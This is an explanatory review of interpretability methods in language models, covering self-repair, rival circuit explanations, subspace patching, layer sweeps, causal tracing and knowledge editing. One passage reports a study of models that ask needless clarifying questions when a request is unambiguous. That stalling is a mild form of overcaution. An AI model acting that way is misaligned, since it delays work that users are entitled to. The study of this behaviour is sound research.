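Wang and colleagues suspected that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Google DeepMind found redundancy in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

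Some of the apparent repair comes from normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. If the head's direct contribution was D and its replacement contributes nothing, then without any other response

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × D

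If the original logit is 15, D is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other part of the network has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

Another cause is that some later neurons cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 point and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so it lowers the total by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but that different neurons did so on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the largest compensating effect on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

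Their most speculative suggestion is that several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads began to move names when they received the stream that the name movers normally read. They also sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing removed, so "backup" describes their role on one set of prompts. Induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to have backups.

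Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a special response to damage at all. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers then varied the signal in these neurons. A dose λ of 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They propose that a later part contributes

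E = own + γ × λ

where "own" and γ are constants for that part. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The part contributes −1 in the normal run and +0.5 once the signal is gone. Someone who ran only those two tests might think that a backup had switched on, although the part follows the same straight line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative γ a counterweight.

Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two other doses fairly well. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. They attribute at most 4.5% of the effect to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda do, perhaps because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily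 shrink the residual stream.

Gong and colleagues' results partly support this account. Their backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any name movers were removed, and the heads' response grew as more were removed. But the predicted doses lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might also fit. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the parts for their connection to words about truth and studied mainly one task.

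If backups are counterweights, they belong to the model's ordinary mechanism, and a circuit that omits them is incomplete even for the intact model. If they are instead dormant until the network is damaged, then damaging it to find the parts that produce a behaviour changes which parts produce it.

Layers also cancel part of one another's output in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this in five of seven model families, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, which means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first if the two are equally long. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, reversing some directions almost completely and strengthening others. The next layer may therefore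 remove a feature found in one layer's output, so finding it there is weak evidence that the model goes on to use it. GPT-2 has backup heads but lacks this pattern, so the pattern can't explain all self-repair.

### Many explanations for one small network

Several explanations can pass the same tests even on an undamaged network, so non-uniqueness is a separate problem from self-repair. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

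They first looked for circuits and then for what each one computes. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, while staying consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, the researchers changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each. Someone who had tested just one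 would have found perfect causal evidence for it and might have stopped there.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

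These totals overstate the disagreement. A circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two, and so does one algorithm placed in two sets of neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. However, researchers often test language model circuits on narrow sets of prompts too. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

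### Patching a dormant pathway

Patching only a subspace of an activation, meaning selected directions within it, can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output through a dormant pathway, which has no effect in normal runs. The chosen directions then appear to carry the concept, although the model normally uses others.

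A network with three neurons is enough to show how this happens. It should output its input, x:

- Neuron 1 equals x, but nothing reads it.
- Neuron 2 is always 0, but the output adds twice its value.
- Neuron 3 equals x, and the output adds its value.

For an input of 3, the activations are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5). A researcher patches activations from the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally. The difference between the runs is (2, 0, 2), and its component along that direction is (1, 1, 0). The patched activations are therefore (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

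The patch appears to succeed completely, but neuron 3, which normally carries x to the output, never changed. Fully replacing the values of neurons 1 and 2 exposes the mistake, because the activations become (5, 0, 3) and the output stays at 3.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defends distributed alignment search, a method that uses training to find directions matching the steps of a proposed algorithm. Wu and colleagues argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that intuitive and desirable explanations also qualify. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

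According to Méloux and colleagues' summary of the exchange, the reply also argues that the directions are still useful for predicting and controlling the output. That is a good reason to use them for steering, but it doesn't show that the model normally stores the information in them, since the patch in the three-neuron example also controls the output perfectly. Makelov and colleagues ask for further evidence that the model itself uses the directions, but they don't reject subspace patching, so the two sides are closer than they may seem.

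### How defenders narrow the choice

The most practical answer to these problems is to require the results of several interventions to agree. Combining removal and restoration of parts distinguishes the two-head networks, and removing groups of heads can expose backups. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, their score ranked backups above other heads 98% of the time, up from 94%. More tests will eliminate some wrong explanations but may still leave several, as with the two XOR algorithms that both passed a strict causal test.

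Another defence is that circuits can differ in detail but match at a higher level of description. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using tokens of different frequencies and repeating each search three times. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of tokens also worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small transformers that used two separate rules, so they weren't simply insensitive.

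This is good evidence that many lists of edges can describe one mechanism, at least for copying. It also means an edge found by a single search may not matter much. The defence is weaker for the XOR networks, where the rival explanations included different algorithms, and it doesn't rule out circuits that vary with the prompt.

Defenders can also prefer the simplest explanation that passes the tests. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. A simpler explanation can also be less complete. For example, the 13-head version of the indirect object circuit leaves out the backup heads.

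## What a peak in a layer sweep shows

Many studies don't consider rival mechanisms and report only the layer where a sweep's curve is highest. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), which examines how language models process good and bad sentiment, patches the residual stream at each layer and treats the layer with the largest effect as the one where the signal is "most causally concentrated". Even if this finding is correct, the model may not compute the sentiment at that layer, because a peak can appear wherever a researcher can read or change the result of that computation.

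### A fact recalled in layer 5 and moved in layer 15

Suppose a model with 24 layers, numbered from 0, completes "The Louvre is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Each landmark's name is one token. In layer 5, the MLP at that token looks up the city and adds it to the residual stream. In layer 15, an attention head copies the city to the last token, and the model outputs it. No other layer affects the result.

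A researcher stores the activations from the Louvre prompt and restores them in the Colosseum run, one layer at a time. Patches to the stream replace its value just after the layer. Recovery would look like this:

| What the researcher restores | Layers 0–4 | Layer 5 | Layers 6–14 | Layer 15 | Layers 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream at the landmark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stream at the last token | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
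| MLP output at the landmark | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attention output at the last token | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The curve for the residual stream at the landmark stays at 100% up to layer 14 and then drops to zero. It doesn't change at layer 5, where the MLP looks up "Paris". Patching below layer 5 restores the name "Louvre", which the layer 5 MLP uses to look up "Paris" again, while patching from layer 5 on restores "Paris" itself. A researcher looking for the highest point could therefore place the recall anywhere from layer 0 to layer 14.

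At the last token, the stream curve reaches 100% at layer 15 and stays there, so it may look as if the last nine layers recall the city. In a real model, small random differences would determine which layer on such a plateau scored highest.

The component curves peak sharply at layers 5 and 15, and both layers contribute. But the peaks are equally high, so a researcher who swept only the attention outputs would conclude that the model recalls the city in layer 15, when that layer only copies it. Component peaks are also easy to miss when several layers each supply part of the signal. If five MLPs each supplied a fifth of it, the peak at layer 5 would become five bumps of about 20%.

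### Rises, drops and first peaks

In a stream curve, the layer where recovery changes is usually more informative than the layer where it is highest. For example, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model compares numbers, places the read-out at layer 20 because recovery at the last token rises most there, from 0.09 to 0.55.

Even a clear rise mainly shows at which layer information arrives. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) studied how a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B chooses between an answer given in the prompt and one it learned in training. Patches to the residual stream suggested that the choice was complete after layer 16. They couldn't show that attention in layers 13 to 16 brought it in, or that layer 24 later suppresses one of the answers. The researchers had to patch individual components to find both.

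The information that arrives at the last word depends on how the two prompts differ. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) swept the residual stream of GPT-2 small on 30 pairs of indirect object prompts, and the last word became the important position only by layers 10 and 11. For prompts that differ only in the repeated name, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found implies an earlier switch, in layers 7 and 8. The 2026 sweep was probably tracking the correct name itself, which the name mover heads copy to the last word in layers 9 and 10, because it also found recovery at that name's position. Recovery there is possible only if the prompts already differed at or before that name.

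A curve's highest point may also come late because the signal has spread by then. *TraceRouter++* (2026), a method for blocking harmful output, traces harmful content from a chosen starting layer. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, its defence success rate was 99.5% when it started from the first local peak in a curve of attention sensitivity, and 84.8% when it started from the highest peak. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, the difference was only one percentage point. Successful blocking is indirect evidence of where a signal begins, since a layer can be a good place to intervene for other reasons.

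### Causal tracing

The most influential layer sweep is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 factual prompts that it completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The method has three runs:

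1. Run the prompt normally and store the stream at every layer and token.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, enough that the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored stream at one token and one layer. Everything after that point responds as usual.

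With P for the probability of the right answer, they calculate

total effect = P(normal) − P(noisy)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(noisy)

The noise lowered the average probability from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream had large effects in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising, because the model has to have the answer there to output it. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. This effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one vector recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. (The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for the same peak, which works out at about 6.5 points.)

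The best layer varied from fact to fact. Restoring the last subject token at each prompt's most effective layer raised the probability to 19.5% on average, a gain of 11 points.

To find out which components were responsible, they tried restoring the output of one MLP or one attention layer at a time, but this had almost no effect. They therefore restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The MLP peak at "layer 17" comes from restoring a window from layer 13 to layer 22. Such a window would turn the one-layer MLP peak in the invented model into a plateau from layer 0 to layer 9.

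To address the ambiguity of the stream curve, Meng and colleagues also restored the subject's stream at a given layer while keeping all later MLP outputs at that token frozen at their noisy values. In the invented model, restoring the landmark's stream after layer 3 would fail because the layer 5 MLP could no longer look up the city, but restoring it after layer 5 would still work. In GPT-2 XL, freezing the later MLPs removed the effect of restoring the stream at the lowest layers, while restoring it at higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between layers. This result is better evidence than the peak itself that middle MLPs help recall the fact.

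Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers add properties of the subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last token. They suggested that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, so even the original interpretation of the peak at layer 15 was about a band of layers rather than that layer alone.

The pattern has exceptions. GPT-2 XL depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric" to recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, and some prompts had no decisive subject token. Traces of two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, looked similar overall, but early attention played a bigger part. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same early and late sites in four models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts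 the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that attention in the earliest layers of Qwen-based models contributes more to factual recall than the MLPs do.

### How the set-up changes the peak

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and got much the same traces, as long as the noise was strong enough. When they reduced the noise to a third of its usual size, the model's performance dropped too little for them to trace anything.

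Replacing the noise with another subject made a larger difference. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, swapping the subject for a similar one, the clear MLP peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high across the window sizes they tried.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that normal text never would. In the indirect object task, noise made GPT-2 small's name movers split their attention between the right name (26%) and the wrong one (21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' contribution then recovered about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when they swapped names instead of adding noise. But part of the gap may reflect a real difference in what the two methods remove. If the subject is a landmark, noise removes everything about it, including the fact that it is a landmark, while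 a swap removes only which landmark it is. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the noise results, and swapping gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

Restoring several layers together also makes a peak higher. With single layers, the peak at layer 15 was weak. For windows of three, five and ten MLPs, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects. This may be because a window blocks corrupted information from entering between its layers, or because the layers do something together that none does alone.

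The output measure affects which token seems important. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers at the last subject token and compared this total with the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the experiment used noise and measured logit difference, the middle subject tokens mattered more than the last one. The claim that recall happens at the last subject token therefore depends partly on using probability as the measure.

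Rewording the prompt can move the peak too. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), who built a tool for exploring such methods and describe it in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced one fact in GPT-2 XL with three prompts:

- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" peaked at layer 16.
- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" peaked at layer 12.
- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" peaked at layer 20.

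For the Space Needle, the peak was at layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with two others. Benz and colleagues tried only a few facts and say the variation needs a proper study. The peaks stayed in the same broad region, as the band account predicts.

The prompts whose traces peaked at layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so in a normal run, whatever the model recalls at those tokens is identical for both prompts. If both peaks are at the subject, the four-layer shift can't come from the recall itself. It must come from how the model uses the information at later tokens, or from the random noise in each trace.

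### When the fact is complete

Another approach is to find the depth at which the subject's stream contains everything that later tokens need. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) do this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* with a test they call locking. They copy the stream at the subject after some layer into every later layer at that position, so those layers can't add anything to it. If the model still answers correctly, the stream already contained the complete fact at the copied layer. In the invented model, locking would fail up to layer 4 and succeed from layer 5, a change that the stream curve at the landmark doesn't show.

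In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts were complete by the early or middle layers. To find the layers that build up a fact, Hochman and colleagues then passed a name such as "Angela Merkel" through only some of the layers, and gave the skipped layers activations for another name, such as "Bill Gates". They looked for a set of layers that still produced the right answer but would not if any layer were removed from it.

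Recalling most facts required more than one layer, and the layers were often not adjacent. Most facts could also be recalled with at least one other set of layers, which is another case of redundancy. This is good evidence that recall doesn't happen in a single layer. It is weaker evidence about which layers the model normally uses, because skipping layers gives later ones inputs they would never receive in an ordinary run.

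### Readable and used

In the invented model, the city stays in the stream at the landmark after layer 15 because nothing removes it. A probe could read "Paris" there in layer 23, but changing the city at that point would have no effect, because the attention head has already copied it. If the probe's training data included the landmarks it is tested on, it could also succeed below layer 5 by learning which city goes with which name. Probe accuracy could then be 100% at every layer.

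Benz and colleagues found a case where an answer that was readable at an early layer was misleading. For "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", the logit lens already had "Seattle" among its top ten tokens at layer 2, which they attribute to a simple association between "downtown" and "Seattle". When they reworded the prompt so that it no longer ended in "downtown", the early "Seattle" disappeared, but the causal trace still peaked at layer 14.

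Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) compared reading and changing a behaviour more systematically in *Human Interventions as Labels*. They gave models a list of three items and a short instruction, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam. The model had to act or ask a question. Many models asked even when only one item fitted. Five of the thirteen model families were suitable for the study because they sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted.

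At each layer, the researchers trained a probe on the stream at the last token to predict whether the model would ask. They then moved the stream along the probe's direction. With d for that direction, as a vector of length 1, and p for the stream's position along it,

new stream = old stream + (target − p) × d

The mild version set the target at the average position of the cases where the model acted. The strong version set it past that average by the distance between the averages of the two groups. If asking cases averaged 2 and acting cases −1, the targets would be −1 and −4. Zavattari and colleagues used one set of cases to choose the layer and another to measure how often needless questions turned into actions.

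| Model | Chosen layer | Depth | Flipped, mild change | Flipped, strong change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 78% | 20% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 of 26 | 81% | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21 of 32 | 66% | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 22 of 40 | 55% | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 22 of 40 | 55% | 75% | 100% |

The probes predicted the choice well before their directions had any effect on it. In Qwen, the strong change flipped the choice in no cases at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. The probes could succeed this early even if the model had not yet decided. The models always picked the most likely token, so the prompt fixed the reply, and a classifier that saw only the prompt's contents predicted Qwen's choice almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99.

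The flip rates show where a researcher can change the choice, which may be later than where the model makes it. If later layers recompute the choice from the prompt, they can override a change at layer 12. The layer a researcher picks can also be one point on a plateau, as with the last token in the invented model. In Phi-4, the strong change flipped every case from layer 22 through layer 34.

The control experiment was also weaker than the flip rates suggest. Random directions flipped no cases at the chosen layers, but the researchers tested them only with the mild change. The two groups hardly differ along a random direction, so this change barely moved the stream. A stronger control used an instruction direction, the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. In Qwen, the mild change flipped 15 of 74 cases along the probe's direction and 5 along the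 instruction direction. In Gemma, it flipped 9 of 76 along the probe's direction and all 76 along the instruction direction. So at the layer chosen for Gemma, another direction controlled the choice better than the probe's did.

A second probe read whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the models, it was usually right even when the model went on to ask a needless question. Zavattari and colleagues pushed the stream further towards "unambiguous" in two of these models, which prevented at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Pushing towards "ambiguous" also had almost no effect, though they could test that on only 13 and 12 cases. The probe could read the information, but the models didn't use it to decide whether to ask, at least along that direction. In Phi-4, by contrast, the activations were much closer to the "ambiguous" side when the model asked needlessly,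 so those questions may reflect real uncertainty about the request.

A failed intervention leaves another possibility, which is that the model uses the information in a form the researcher didn't change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this in November, in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They studied models trained on both images and text, and took the direction that separates a model's average text activation from its average image activation. They then removed that direction while the model worked on text-only problems, some of which involved imagining a space. Their measure was

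selective damage = change in accuracy on logic tasks − change in accuracy on spatial tasks

Selective damage is positive when removing the direction lowers accuracy more on spatial tasks than on other tasks. In Chameleon-7B, a probe along the direction performed best at layer 5, which is also where removing the direction did the most damage. Accuracy fell by 27.6 points on a navigation task and rose by 5.6 on a logic task, giving selective damage of 33.2 points.

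BAGEL, another of the models, uses one path to interpret images and another to generate them. On the interpreting path, a probe given only the position along the direction was right 73% of the time, clearly better than with random directions. But removing the direction did not selectively impair spatial tasks. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on logic tasks. The path therefore seems to hold spatial information mixed with information the model needs for other tasks. None of the interventions isolated the spatial information, but Zhang and colleagues only tried removing linear directions and combinations of them.

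Curves from different tests can disagree even when they cover the same layers. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared how strongly each layer reacts to altered input, how much patching that layer restores the answer, and how much a small trained add-on there helps. The three measures did not agree in the five models the paper covers. The add-on results bear on the separate question of whether a peak can guide edits.

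### From a peak to the parts behind it

A peak gives a researcher looking for a circuit a place to start. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then smaller components, and finally the paths between them. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) followed this order in Gemma 2 9B, using prompts where every sum in the examples was one too high. The first round of patching pointed to layers 32, 36 and 39 at the last equals sign and to a number of heads. The researchers then used path patching to study the circuit in detail.

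Patching whole layers and patching single heads can give quite different results, as Liu's study of Pythia-1B shows. In the study, eight examples labelled "cat" make the model answer "cat" for descriptions of dogs. The model has 16 layers with eight heads each. Liu patched attention outputs from a prompt with balanced labels into the all-"cat" prompt, first by layer and then by head. Recovery is the share of the lost probability of "dog" that patching restored.

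| Restored attention outputs | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 47.8% |
| Layer 11 | 42.4% |
| Layer 10 | 25.9% |
| Any other single layer | under 11% |
| Layers 7, 10 and 11 together | 98.4% |
| Head 10.5, the best single head | 16.7% |
| Heads 10.5 and 8.0 | 39.1% |
| Heads 10.5, 8.0, 7.2 and 10.4 | 87.6% |
| The eight best heads | 129.8% |

The layer sweep was a good guide to the importance of layer 7, which was in all ten of the best three-layer combinations out of the 560 that Liu tested. But it understated the importance of layer 8, which restored less than 11% on its own. The best combination was layers 7, 8 and 11, and layer 8 also contains the second-best single head.

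Layer 11 had the opposite pattern. It came second in the layer sweep, but none of its heads was among the best eight. Its effect may be spread over many heads, or may depend on several changing together. A researcher who searched for important heads only in the three highest-ranked layers would have missed head 8.0 and probably found no comparable head in layer 11.

The four heads together also restored more than the sum of their separate effects. No head restored more than 16.7% alone, so four heads with independent effects could have restored at most 67%. Part of the excess may come from measuring probability, which doesn't rise in proportion to the logits.

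The four heads were enough to restore most of the right answer, but zeroing the two heads that most directly promote "cat", 10.5 and 11.2, didn't help, perhaps because other heads can still promote it. The two seem to work in parallel, since path patching showed that only 1.6% of the effect of one passed through the other. Zeroing them also lowered accuracy on balanced prompts, which suggests that they promote whichever labels the examples contain.

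## Does a location predict what editing or steering will do?

The four heads in Liu's study were a good place to correct the model's answer, whether or not the model depends on them. Researchers often expect the layer that computes a behaviour to also be the best place to change it. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* around locating a behaviour first and then changing it. Meng and colleagues also worked in this order, using causal tracing to find the middle MLPs and then designing a method for editing facts there. Other researchers compared traces and edits one fact at a time and found that a fact's trace was almost no help in choosing the layer to edit, even though Meng and colleagues' edits had worked well and seemed to confirm the location.

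### How a factual edit works

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only the second matrix of one MLP, W. It treats this matrix as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the stream there. To make a model complete "The Louvre is in" with "Rome", a researcher

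1. records the key at "Louvre";
2. uses gradient descent to find a new value, v*, that makes the model answer "Rome";
3. adds a matrix Δ to W so that the same key now produces v*.

Benz and colleagues give the update as

Δ = (v* − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Δ by k gives v* − Wk, exactly the change the edit needs. For another key j, the MLP's output moves in the same direction, scaled by (C⁻¹k)ᵀj / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk). If that ratio is 0.05 for "Colosseum", its output moves only a twentieth as far.

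The second step can use any value that produces the new answer, even if this MLP didn't supply the old one. This helps explain why edits can work in unexpected places.

Edits can also fail for reasons unrelated to location. If the denominator is very small, Δ becomes huge. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, the denominator was about a thousandfold below its usual range, the size of Δ was about a thousandfold above its usual range, and perplexity rose 50-fold. Earlier work had linked such collapses to one-token subjects at the start of a prompt. Edits to the two-word subject "Sri Lanka" and to "Germany" in the middle of a prompt did no such damage.

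### Tracing and editing the same facts

Meng and colleagues had compared average traces with average edit success. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs at every layer, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and calculated

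rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises p from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 50%.

Researchers usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Facts with weaker traces at layer 6 tended to be slightly easier to edit there (the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13). They should have been harder to edit if traces show where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

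Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores the edit layer and the tracing effect each explained. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the edit layer raised the share explained only from 94.7% to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it seems. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so nearly all of the variation must come from the difference between that layer and the rest. Scores this close to the maximum also left little variation for the traces to predict. But the negative result doesn't depend on these high scores. On reworded prompts, the edit layer explained 27.9% of the variation in success, and adding the trace raised this to just 30.3%. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for the 74 facts with traces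 concentrated in a few layers.

Inserting a false fact may be the wrong edit to compare with tracing, which restores a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks. They also added three editing methods: MEMIT (which spreads a similar edit over several layers), fine-tuning one MLP, and fine-tuning five MLPs. The table gives the most that tracing added to the prediction with any of the four methods, in percentage points of variation explained.

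| Task | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

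Fact forcing copies the tracing set-up, including the noise, and has little practical use. Even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose a layer.

These results are about the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with drawing attention to MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

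### Why the traces may have failed to predict the edits

One explanation is that the traces were wrong about individual facts. Benz and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can move the peak by several layers. Hase and colleagues found that changing the size of the restored window also moves it, mainly because windows near either end of the network contain fewer layers. But they got the same negative result when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero, so the problem isn't specific to causal tracing.

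Another explanation is that the traces were right, but an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In the invented model from the previous section, an edit to the layer 10 MLP could cancel the "Paris" that layer 5 had retrieved and add "Rome" before the layer 15 head reads the stream. Tracing MLP outputs would correctly identify layer 5, and the edit at layer 10 would still work. In GPT-J, ROME scored above 96% even at layer 25, which left only three layers to carry the new answer from the subject to the end of the prompt.

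A single example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (from "South Africa") first ranked top in the logit lens at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" ranked top by layer 24. This is what we would expect from an override, since the edited fact evidently didn't just replace the old one in the same process.

Hase and colleagues found their override hypothesis surprising because earlier work on BERT had suggested that a transformer's layers can't be freely reordered. Later evidence makes the hypothesis more plausible. Lad and colleagues could swap neighbouring middle layers with little harm, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output means much the same at most depths.

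Another possibility is that editing is the wrong test of a location. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a normal run carries information, while editing shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. This conclusion is compatible with the override explanation and is probably the best reading of their results. But if a failed prediction about editing doesn't count against a localisation claim, a successful edit is weak evidence for it at best.

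### Successful edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025) made this second point with an experiment in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They repeated an earlier study that had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then steered those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. Steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. This result alone would seem to be strong evidence that truthfulness depends on the chosen heads.

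However, the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes. A head where the probe did badly would also tend to get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. With o for the outputs of all the heads in a layer and W for the matrix that writes them to the stream, the edit is

new stream = old stream + (a · o) × Wb

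Training sets a, which controls the strength of the edit at each token, and b, which controls the edit's direction. An edit is confined to certain heads by setting the parts of b that belong to the other heads to zero.

The trained edits at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did many of the trained edits at random heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had scored well with the probe.

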